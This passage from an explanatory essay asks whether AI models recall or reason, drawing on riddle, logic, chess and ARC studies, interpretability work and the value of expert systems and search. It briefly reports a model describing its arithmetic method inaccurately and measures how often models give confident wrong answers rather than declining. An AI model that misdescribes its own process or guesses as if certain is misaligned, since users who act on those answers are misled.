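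None of the models used extended thinking, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the results describe quick answers, where memory should have the most influence. Some of the look-alikes are also odd questions. Someone who asks what to call a fly with wings presumably has a joke in mind, so it is reasonable to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence, that riddle-like questions nearly always contain a trick, and reply that models still fail to check whether a particular question needs one. Their reply seems right for most of the nine models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

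The Novel Operator Test does something similar with logic. A logical operator combines two statements, each true or false, into one true or false result. AND, for example, gives "true" only if both statements are true. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave invented names to less common operators and printed the full table of results for each operator in the prompt. They then asked models to evaluate chains such as ((A TARN B) TARN C) TARN D.

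On chains of five operators, GPT-4o was right 99.5% of the time with both the familiar and the renamed operators. But it wrote an average of 141 tokens for the familiar ones and 343 for the renamed ones, and it answered every chain of ANDs or ORs with a single token. Rao and colleagues interpret the single-token answers as retrieval, but they could equally be easy calculations. A chain of ANDs is true only if every statement in it is true, and a model can check six statements in one pass without remembering any particular chain. A short answer shows that the model wrote out little working, but the model may still have calculated it.

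A model's errors can help show whether it recalled an answer or worked it out. GPT-4o answered TARN questions with two operators in the chain in about five tokens and got 36% right. When the chain had three operators, it wrote more than 300 tokens of working and got 98% right. Claude Sonnet 4 made 14 errors on two-step chains of an operator called DREM, and all 14 were the answers AND would have given, so it had apparently substituted an operator it knew well.

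One of the invented names, ZENT, stood for XOR, a familiar operator that gives "true" when exactly one of two statements is true. With five operators in the chain, no model did significantly worse on ZENT than on XOR, so the strange name alone did not make the task much harder. In chains of eight or nine operators, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 66% on the other renamed operators but 92% to 96% on ZENT, so its difficulty must have been with the unfamiliar logic rather than the names.

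A wrong final answer doesn't prove that a model failed to reason, either. In 31 cases with seven operators, Claude Sonnet 4 carried out every step correctly and then stated the wrong final answer. When the researchers showed it those steps in a new conversation and asked for the value at the last step, it gave the correct value every time.

### Chess positions that nobody has studied

Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what is in their training data, but chess offers a way to estimate how familiar a problem is. Players have analysed the common openings for centuries, while most of the roughly 10⁴³ legal positions have never occurred in any game. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred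 at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the second, they started from the normal opening position and made ten random legal moves for each side. For the third, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They asked each model for the best move and evaluated its answer with a chess program far stronger than any person. The score is the average centipawn loss, which is how much worse the model's move leaves the position than the best move would have, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

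| | Well-known positions | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Tokens per move, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |
| Reduction in GPT-5's loss due to reasoning | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| The same reduction per 1,000 tokens | 22.5% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

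Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves, which come from models at their lowest reasoning settings, as their strongest evidence. Random positions may be harder to play well, so bad moves there could reflect difficulty instead of unfamiliarity. But the rules for legal moves are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should be able to apply them to any position. Checking whether a move is legal can still take more work in some positions, for instance when the king is under attack. Difficulty therefore probably explains part of the increase, but it seems very unlikely to explain all of a rise from 0.2% to 51.6%.

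The last row of the table supports their claim that reasoning helps less when a model has few similar examples to draw on. GPT-5 reduced its loss by 22.5% for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning in well-known positions, but by only 3.8% in random ones. Part of this contrast comes from the measure, which divides the total percentage reduction by the number of tokens. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, and GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on a random position, so even perfect play would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

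We can correct for this by assuming that every 1,000 tokens removes the same fraction of the remaining loss. That fraction is then about 35%, 15% and 6% as positions become less familiar, so reasoning still helps proportionately less in unfamiliar positions. In absolute terms, reasoning helped more in random positions, where it reduced the loss by about 32 centipawns per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 12 in well-known ones, because GPT-5 had much more loss to remove.

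Pleiss and colleagues conclude that chains of thought "act primarily as amplifiers of memorization". Their data don't support so strong a claim. Reasoning cut GPT-5's loss by 65% in the positions where memory could help least, which is a large effect if reasoning mainly amplifies memory. Even with reasoning, though, GPT-5 lost about three pawns' worth per move in those positions, compared with about an eighth of a pawn in well-known ones. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these effect sizes may be out of date.

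### People fail these tests too

People also do better with familiar material. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master far outperformed a beginner on positions from real games, but not when the pieces were placed at random. In a well-known logic puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule has been broken. Most get it right when the rule is about the legal drinking age, but very few do when a rule with the same logic is about letters and numbers.

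A drop in a system's score on unfamiliar questions shows that familiarity contributes to the score, but the system may still be doing plenty of reasoning. People also do worse on unfamiliar questions, and that doesn't prove they don't reason.

Comparing how people and models fail can reveal more. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 adults, who answered 80.5% of the look-alikes correctly but only 50.5% of the real riddles, missing the tricks in them. The models did better on the real riddles than on the look-alikes, where they found tricks that weren't there. Memory is a natural explanation for the difference, since the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the models, which had to answer without extended thinking, while the participants had as long as they liked.

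The chess study did not test human players. Pleiss and colleagues cite evidence that people keep to the rules in strange positions, where someone who knows the game may play badly but will seldom move a bishop like a knight. But people normally look at a board, while the models read the position as a line of letters and digits. Many club players would probably make illegal moves if they had to play from that line alone. A fair test would give people and models the same text and the same amount of time.

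Users can often tell when a question is unusual and check the answer more carefully. They are less likely to check the answer to a look-alike riddle, because the question seems easy and the model's wrong answer is fluent.

### Tasks of a new kind

A model that remembers how to solve a type of problem will do just as well when the numbers change, so rewritten questions can't show whether it could have found the method itself. To test that, researchers need tasks that require a method the model hasn't practised.

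*OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) describes a mathematics benchmark built for this purpose at Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. It has three kinds of test, adapted from Boden's three kinds of creativity. In the exploratory test, a model is trained on easy problems and then has to apply the same method to larger ones, such as going from an octagon to a twelve-sided figure. In the compositional test, it is trained on two skills separately and then needs both for one problem, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and using it to solve an equation. In the transformative test, the method it learned no longer works well and it has to find another. For example, one training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can do by going through the cases. The matching test problem requires a clever way of working backwards.

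In one study, small models were trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. Their accuracy rose by an average of 38 points on problems like those in training and by 19 points on somewhat harder ones. It rose much less on problems that combined skills the models had learned separately, and it stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new method.

This design helps because the researchers knew what the models had practised. They didn't know everything in the models' earlier training text, so a score of zero is more informative than a high score. A model that scores zero evidently lacks the new method or can't tell when to use it, while one that scores well might have invented the method or read about it. The results also come from models with 7 billion weights and a short course of practice, so they are weak evidence of what today's largest systems can do.

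Chollet's ARC puzzles avoid part of this problem because each one has its own rule. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The final test puzzles are secret. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24.03% of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results announced on 4 December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25%. EconoTimes gives the same score in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The systems ran without internet access, so they couldn't look anything up.

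*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry in which several copies of an open model each write and test a program that turns the first grid into the second. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, in twelve hours on four modest processors. A program that reproduces every example is good evidence that the system worked out a rule, though a wrong rule can sometimes fit a few examples.

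ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Leading models scored below 1% at its release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%.

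These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when that software kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, but 62.7% with the standard software, which carried forward only the notes the model saved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the software retained its reasoning and compressed long histories. So some of the low scores of early 2026 came from models losing track of what they had already discovered, rather than being unable to work it out.

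Recalling particular answers can't explain results like these, because the test games aren't public. ARC Prize also observed GPT-6 Astra writing down each game's rules in its own shorthand as it discovered them, and using them to plan. The scores show that current systems can work out unfamiliar rules within this kind of puzzle. To judge how efficiently they learn, in Chollet's sense, we would also need to know how much they had practised on similar games, which remains unclear. Developers can train on the public examples and generate many more, which is what Chollet meant by buying skill. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, but one of the selected submissions for each competition used weights improved by reinforcement learning.

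### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to find out which training documents led to an answer. Removing a document and training the model again would show its effect, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. A method called influence functions instead uses the model's weights to estimate how much more or less probable the answer would have been if a document had counted slightly more in training.

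Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The answer itself often appeared in the most influential documents for factual questions, but almost never for mathematical ones. The mathematical answers depended on documents that showed how to do the calculation, such as worked examples and computer code. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with others that had different numbers.

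The finding is two years old, is limited to easy mathematics, and relies on an approximate method and a small sample of the training data. But it fits the distinction between retrieval and reasoning well. To answer a factual question, a model needs a source that contains the fact, while for a calculation it can draw on many sources that contain only the procedure. The finding also means the models learned to reason from examples of reasoning, so a model still depends on its training data when it works out an answer.

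Other researchers trace the steps inside the model as it answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model, so that many of its components corresponded to recognisable concepts. They then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Components for Texas became active first and helped activate components for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that it had used the intermediate step, since a stored link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced Sacramento.

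The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas. The model had partly recalled the answer and partly worked it out, in a single pass. It also combined recall and calculation to add 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the rough size of the sum, while another had in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, so a model's own account of its method isn't reliable evidence of what it did. But the tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

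Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found a single measurement that shows whether a model is recalling or reasoning. As a model reads a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points for questions that need reasoning, did the same for questions that need memory, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. A question's position along that direction indicates which group it resembles. In four families of small models, the direction separated the two groups across several subjects and languages. Programming questions, which need both abilities, fell near the middle.

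The researchers then pushed the models along this direction while the models answered questions. Pushing Llama 3 8B towards reasoning raised its score on a broad academic test's reasoning questions from 24.2% to 33.5%. Pushing it the other way raised its score on the memory questions from 41.1% to 48.3%. The researchers also pushed models away from reasoning on GSM8K and its rewritten version, *GSM-Symbolic*. Scores fell further on the rewritten problems, which suggests that the models had memorized some of the originals. Comparing the same push on both sets is also a useful check on the changed-question method.

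*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) re-examined the claim using a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 400 questions, half of them mathematics problems and half factual questions of similar length. A single direction again separated the two groups almost perfectly, but so did a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions. Given one random question from each group, the classifier could tell which was which about 99% of the time. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so a direction that separates them may reflect the subject more than how the model produces its answer.

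The direction also changed with training. Nabi compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction recalculated after training still separated the groups, but one measured before training would be unreliable afterwards.

Vocabulary alone doesn't explain why pushing a model along the direction changes its scores, so Hong and colleagues have found something that affects behaviour. It could be a switch between recall and reasoning, or a tendency to treat a question as mathematics and write out the working. Nabi didn't repeat the pushing experiments, and neither study tested a large current model. A better test would use pairs of questions with nearly identical wording, such as the riddles and their look-alikes, where a model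 can recall one answer but has to work out the other.

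## What a large store of knowledge is worth without inventiveness

A system that could give every published answer and follow every known method could still be very useful, even if it never had an original idea and couldn't solve a problem for which it had no method.

The argument that such a system would be valuable is that somebody has already answered most of the questions people face, but people often don't have the answers because finding one and fitting it to their own case takes hours of work or an expert's fee. A system that holds the answers therefore saves people a lot of time and money, even if it adds nothing to what humanity knows. It is worth even more if known facts also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. The argument also assumes that the answers are right, or that users can tell when they aren't, though this premise often goes unstated.

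### The knowledge principle

In the 1960s many AI researchers expected progress to come from better general methods of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to a different view while building Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, longer version 1991) calls this view the Knowledge Principle. It holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about it, and only secondarily because of how it reasons.

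The main example is a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. The limits of three-dimensional space alone left Dendral with 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814. Rules for reading the output of a mass spectrometer, which weighs fragments of the molecule, left 1,284,792, and basic chemistry left 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field, left one, so it no longer mattered how well the program could search.

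Dendral's knowledge was powerful because it was applied to fresh evidence, so the example is slightly less favourable to stored knowledge than it looks. A rule for interpreting a spectrum can't eliminate any candidates until somebody has measured the sample. The two steps that used measurements did nearly all the narrowing, reducing the candidates by factors of about 11 and 1.07 million, while the other two reduced them by factors of 2.9 and 1.2.

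Lenat and Feigenbaum also describe how the value of knowledge changes as a program gets more of it. With too little, the program can't state the problem. After that, each addition helps more than the last, until the program is as competent as a typical practitioner. They estimate that for many practical tasks, a program needs only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to reach this level, and about as many again to cover most of the rare cases. Rules beyond that are seldom needed.

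MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Its reasoning was simple. It took each possible conclusion and looked for rules that could establish it. In a study published in 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis with those of five specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing where each came from, and found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists. Each percentage comes from 80 judgments, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two judgments. The study is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists on these cases, but weak evidence that it was better.

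Despite this result, MYCIN never went into routine use. To get at its knowledge, a doctor had to sit at a separate terminal and type answers to a long series of questions, which could take half an hour.

XCON was much more successful commercially. The Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers assembled from thousands of possible parts, and its staff often shipped orders with missing or incompatible parts. From 1980, XCON checked the orders and worked out how to arrange the parts. Digital's own estimates of the savings ranged from about $25 million to $40 million a year. XCON didn't invent anything, but it couldn't just look up every answer, because many orders were combinations that nobody had placed before. Lenat and Feigenbaum count methods and rules of thumb as knowledge, along with facts, so a program can have knowledge in their sense and still reason its way to each answer.

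### What the critics said

Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves pointed out that the main weakness of these programs was that they failed abruptly outside their subject. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, they wrote, might conclude that a rusty ten-year-old car had measles. People can fall back on general knowledge or compare the problem with something familiar. If somebody drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through. A scheduling program that treats the machine as either working or broken can't make that distinction.

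Lenat and Feigenbaum's remedy was to add still more knowledge, in the form of common sense that people share but rarely write down. Lenat had started a project called Cyc in 1984 to enter it by hand. The two expected this to take fewer than a million entries, about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. By Lenat's death in 2023, Cyc had taken about ten times as much labour and contained tens of millions of statements, but it still hadn't reached the point where it could learn mostly by reading, as they had hoped.

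The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith replied to the 1991 version in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from a broad intuition to a construction plan, without asking what it takes for a stored sentence to mean anything to the system that stores it. In his view, meaning depends partly on the situation and on how somebody uses the sentence, so an intelligent system must connect its statements to the things they are about, a task that an encyclopedia leaves to its reader. For example, "The pharmacy closes in ten minutes" is useful only to someone who knows which pharmacy it refers to, when the ten minutes began and how far away the pharmacy is.

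Part of Smith's objection no longer holds, because language models are good at using the surrounding text to work out what a sentence means. But a model that receives only a typed question still has no information about the user's situation beyond what the user has mentioned.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton later argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs for chess, Go and speech recognition, and that general methods using more computation to search and learn had then beaten those programs. This counts heavily against Cyc. Lenat and Feigenbaum had said that learning couldn't supply the initial stock of common sense and that people would have to enter it one piece at a time, but language models acquired it by predicting text. Sutton's argument counts less against the Knowledge Principle, because a language model still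 needs a great deal of knowledge to be useful, however it got it.

### How much work calls for anything new

The first premise was that somebody has already answered most of the questions people face. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software firm and sorted their chats by topic. Half of all conversations were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and the 16 most common topics made up more than 90%. These figures overstate how often the same question comes up, because two conversations on the same topic can need different answers. But they suggest that an agent rarely meets a kind of problem that no colleague has seen.

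Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* concludes that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work. US labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development, and Epoch AI attributes about the same to public research, so the two together account for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

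A fifth probably understates research's contribution, because new technology is partly why firms buy more equipment. In the standard textbook model of growth, firms invest until another machine no longer pays for itself, and a better technique makes investment worthwhile again. If labour's weight in output is 0.6, the figure Epoch AI uses, each percentage point of growth from new techniques eventually leads to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, points of growth in output per hour. Research would then account for 0.67 of the 1.9 points, or about 35%. Epoch AI considers a similar objection, that the data understate the effect of research. It replies that even if research caused all the growth that labour and capital can't explain, a given percentage increase in research spending would raise output only half as much as the same increase in labour.

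The value of invention also depends on the period we consider. An extra 0.67% a year hardly matters over two years, but it doubles output per hour in about a century. Everything in today's store of knowledge was once new, so an economy that stopped inventing would keep benefiting from old ideas but gradually run out of better ones to adopt.

Epoch AI's argument gives good reason to think that a system can be worth a lot without being inventive, but it doesn't show that knowledge alone is enough. Most wages go to ordinary work, which includes lifting patients, driving lorries and keeping a project on track for months. Epoch AI makes the same point about research. It reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed only abstract reasoning. From this it predicted that AI would take over many ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. Mathematics may be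 an exception, since AI systems have already solved open problems in it, but it needs very little besides reasoning and a way to check that reasoning.

### Getting answers to the people who need them

The support study also tested whether easy access to known answers helps agents. The firm gave its agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting.

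Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain and resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats. New agents started at about 1.8 problems per hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it.

If the assistant had mainly saved typing, the best agents should have benefited too. They did not improve, which fits the explanation Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour, that the assistant passed on what the best agents already knew. The agents who received this knowledge retained some of it. When the software failed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not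 among those who had often ignored them. The outages were rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Agents presumably knew the common answers already, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. When it had too few, it made no suggestion. Stored answers are most useful for questions that come up often enough for somebody to have recorded the answer, but too rarely for the person asking to know it.

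Other trials show that people don't always benefit from having knowledge within reach. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) described medical situations to 1,298 members of the British public and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the full description named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, this is very close to the problem Smith described, because the models had the medical knowledge but lacked the facts of the case.

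Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, but those who had been doing badly got about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. The support agents showed the opposite pattern, probably because their assistant had learned from successful answers to the same firm's questions, so novices could safely copy it. With general business advice, owners still have to decide which suggestions suit their business, and those who most needed help may have been the least able to judge.

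### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand math problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades and had made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the announcement. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of any solutions.

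This was impressive retrieval. A solution can be hard to find if it appears as a side remark in a paper about something else, uses different terms from the problem or is in another language. A keyword search would probably miss it, but a model can recognise that two differently worded statements are about the same thing. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, had described one of these finds more accurately a few days earlier, when he reported GPT-5's discovery that a problem on the list had been solved about twenty years before.

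For a mathematician about to spend six months on one of these problems, an old paper with the solution may be worth nearly as much as a new proof. But finding ten such papers shows that GPT-5 could search the literature well, and gives almost no reason to expect it to solve a problem that no paper solves. (AI systems have since produced new proofs for some Erdős problems, which is separate evidence.) In a January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026), Weil defended the more modest claim that, although models weren't yet ready to make novel discoveries, sparing scientists from struggling with problems already solved was itself a way to speed up science.

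### Knowledge that is missing or out of date

A store of published answers leaves out what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. An experienced support agent may sense from a customer's first message that the real problem isn't the one described, but be unable to state a rule for it. Expert systems could use such knowledge only if an interviewer turned it into rules.

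Machine learning partly avoids this difficulty because it works from examples. In a 2023 draft of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant learned tacit knowledge from the best agents' conversations, and they found some evidence that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. This was possible because support agents do their whole job in writing and the firm keeps the transcripts. There is no such record of a plumber's sense of how hard to turn an old valve, so a model trained on text can learn only what plumbers have written about it.

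The assistant in the support study can't invent solutions, so it depends on people for new ones. The conversations of the most skilled agents are used to train later versions, but these agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, the assistant may become less able to deal with new problems. They found no sign of this during the study, which covered only a fairly short period.

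Stored facts also go out of date. In the late 1980s XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and Digital's engineers changed about half of them every year as the company introduced new products. A language model's weights stay the same until its developers train it again. If 10% of the facts in a field change each year, a model whose training text ended 18 months ago will be wrong on roughly 15% of the facts it learned there (1 − 0.9^1.5). It may state an outdated tax rate as confidently as the boiling point of water, because nothing in its training text contradicted the old rate.

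Search can correct many of these errors if the model looks the fact up and finds a current page. The model will look facts up more reliably if it can identify which ones are likely to have changed. Recognising the limits of its knowledge also matters for facts it never learned.

### What guessing costs

A model that doesn't know a fact can say so or make up an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models do each with its AA-Omniscience test, which it launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. All but three of the models it tested at launch gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The company argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that always guess.

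Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version, which takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part, and calculates the share it answered wrongly. The company calls this the hallucination rate, but "guess rate" is plainer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort is 4%.

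To see how much this matters, suppose that two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and that one has a guess rate of 59% and the other 4%. A right answer is worth 1 and "I don't know" is worth nothing. If a is the share of right answers, g the guess rate and c the cost of a wrong answer, the average value per question is

a − c × g × (1 − a).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 2, the first model averages 0.6 − 2 × 0.59 × 0.4, or about 0.13 points per question. The second averages 0.6 − 2 × 0.04 × 0.4, or about 0.57. Both models know the same amount, but by this measure the second is more than four times as useful to someone who acts on every answer.

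Real models differ both in how much they know and in how often they guess. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. This means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, so its guess rate was about 57%. The table compares it with the two imaginary models.

| Cost of a wrong answer | 60% right, 59% guess rate | 60% right, 4% guess rate | Claude Fable 5.2 |
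|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 5 | −0.58 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most valuable of the three models as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 times the benefit of a right one. Above that, the cautious model is better, although it knows much less. A wrong answer does almost no harm when someone is settling a pub argument, but when someone is checking whether two medicines are safe together, the harm could be far more than five times the benefit of a right answer.

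A model that answers only when it is sure will withhold some right answers. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and the model's chance of being right is p, then answering is worthwhile when p − c(1 − p) is greater than zero, which means p must exceed c/(1 + c). When c is 2, the model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds sure. Developers can sometimes reduce guessing without giving up right answers. The guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no drop in accuracy. But a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest, at 8%.

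The test questions are deliberately hard, so these calculations make guessing look worse than it would be for most everyday questions. If both imaginary models knew 95% of the answers and a wrong answer still counted as −2, the model that often guesses would average 0.89 per question and the cautious one 0.95.

Users can also protect themselves by checking answers. Suppose that a check always reveals whether an answer is right. With 60% accuracy, the model that often guesses answers about 84% of questions, and checking all its answers avoids an average loss of 0.47 per question asked. This is worthwhile if the effort of each check counts as a loss of less than 0.47/0.84, or about 0.56. For the cautious model, the threshold is only about 0.05, so most users would sensibly trust its answers without checking. People ask a machine largely to avoid looking things up, and they have to do some of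 that work anyway if the model often guesses. Mathematicians could check GPT-5's claims about the Erdős problems by reading the papers it had found, but someone who asks for a fact and gets no source may have to do the whole search again.

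## Whether known facts hold discoveries nobody has noticed

A store of published facts would be more useful if combining some of them revealed a discovery that nobody had made. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that medical journals contained such discoveries, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". One group of researchers may publish evidence that A affects B, while another publishes evidence that B affects C. If neither group reads the other's journals, perhaps nobody will ask whether A affects C, even though the evidence suggesting it is already in print.

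*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* also describes other forms of undiscovered knowledge, including published results that refute a hypothesis without anyone noticing, and weak pieces of evidence that are convincing only when combined. All of these forms require more than finding the right document, whereas the old papers that GPT-5 found on the Erdős problems already contained complete solutions.

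### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, the small arteries of the fingers and toes tighten in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb. By the mid-1980s there were about 2,000 articles on the syndrome and about 1,000 on dietary fish oil, with almost no contact between the two fields. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson went through the titles by hand. He noticed that patients with Raynaud's tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. The fish-oil articles reported that one of the oil's fatty acids made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump, so he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

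The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Coffee reduces tiredness, and people with anaemia are often tired, but coffee doesn't treat anaemia. Similarly, thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. Swanson's method produces a hypothesis that researchers still have to test on patients.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Researchers exposed the patients' hands to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients with no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's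 came from another disease didn't benefit.

These numbers are small enough that the result could be due to chance. If fish oil did nothing and six of the 20 patients were going to improve anyway, chance would put at least five of the six in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time. Twenty years later, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) reviewed three trials of fatty acids for Raynaud's and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements studied. It also rated most trials in the area as poor quality, so fish oil could still have a modest effect.

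Few researchers followed up on the idea. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers that mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil and found five. Three of them, including Swanson's, were about mining text for discoveries.

### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's second case has held up better. In 1988 he described eleven indirect links between migraine and a lack of magnesium. One involved spreading depression, a wave of disturbed activity that crosses the surface of the brain and probably causes the visual disturbances some people have before a migraine. Magnesium tends to suppress these waves.

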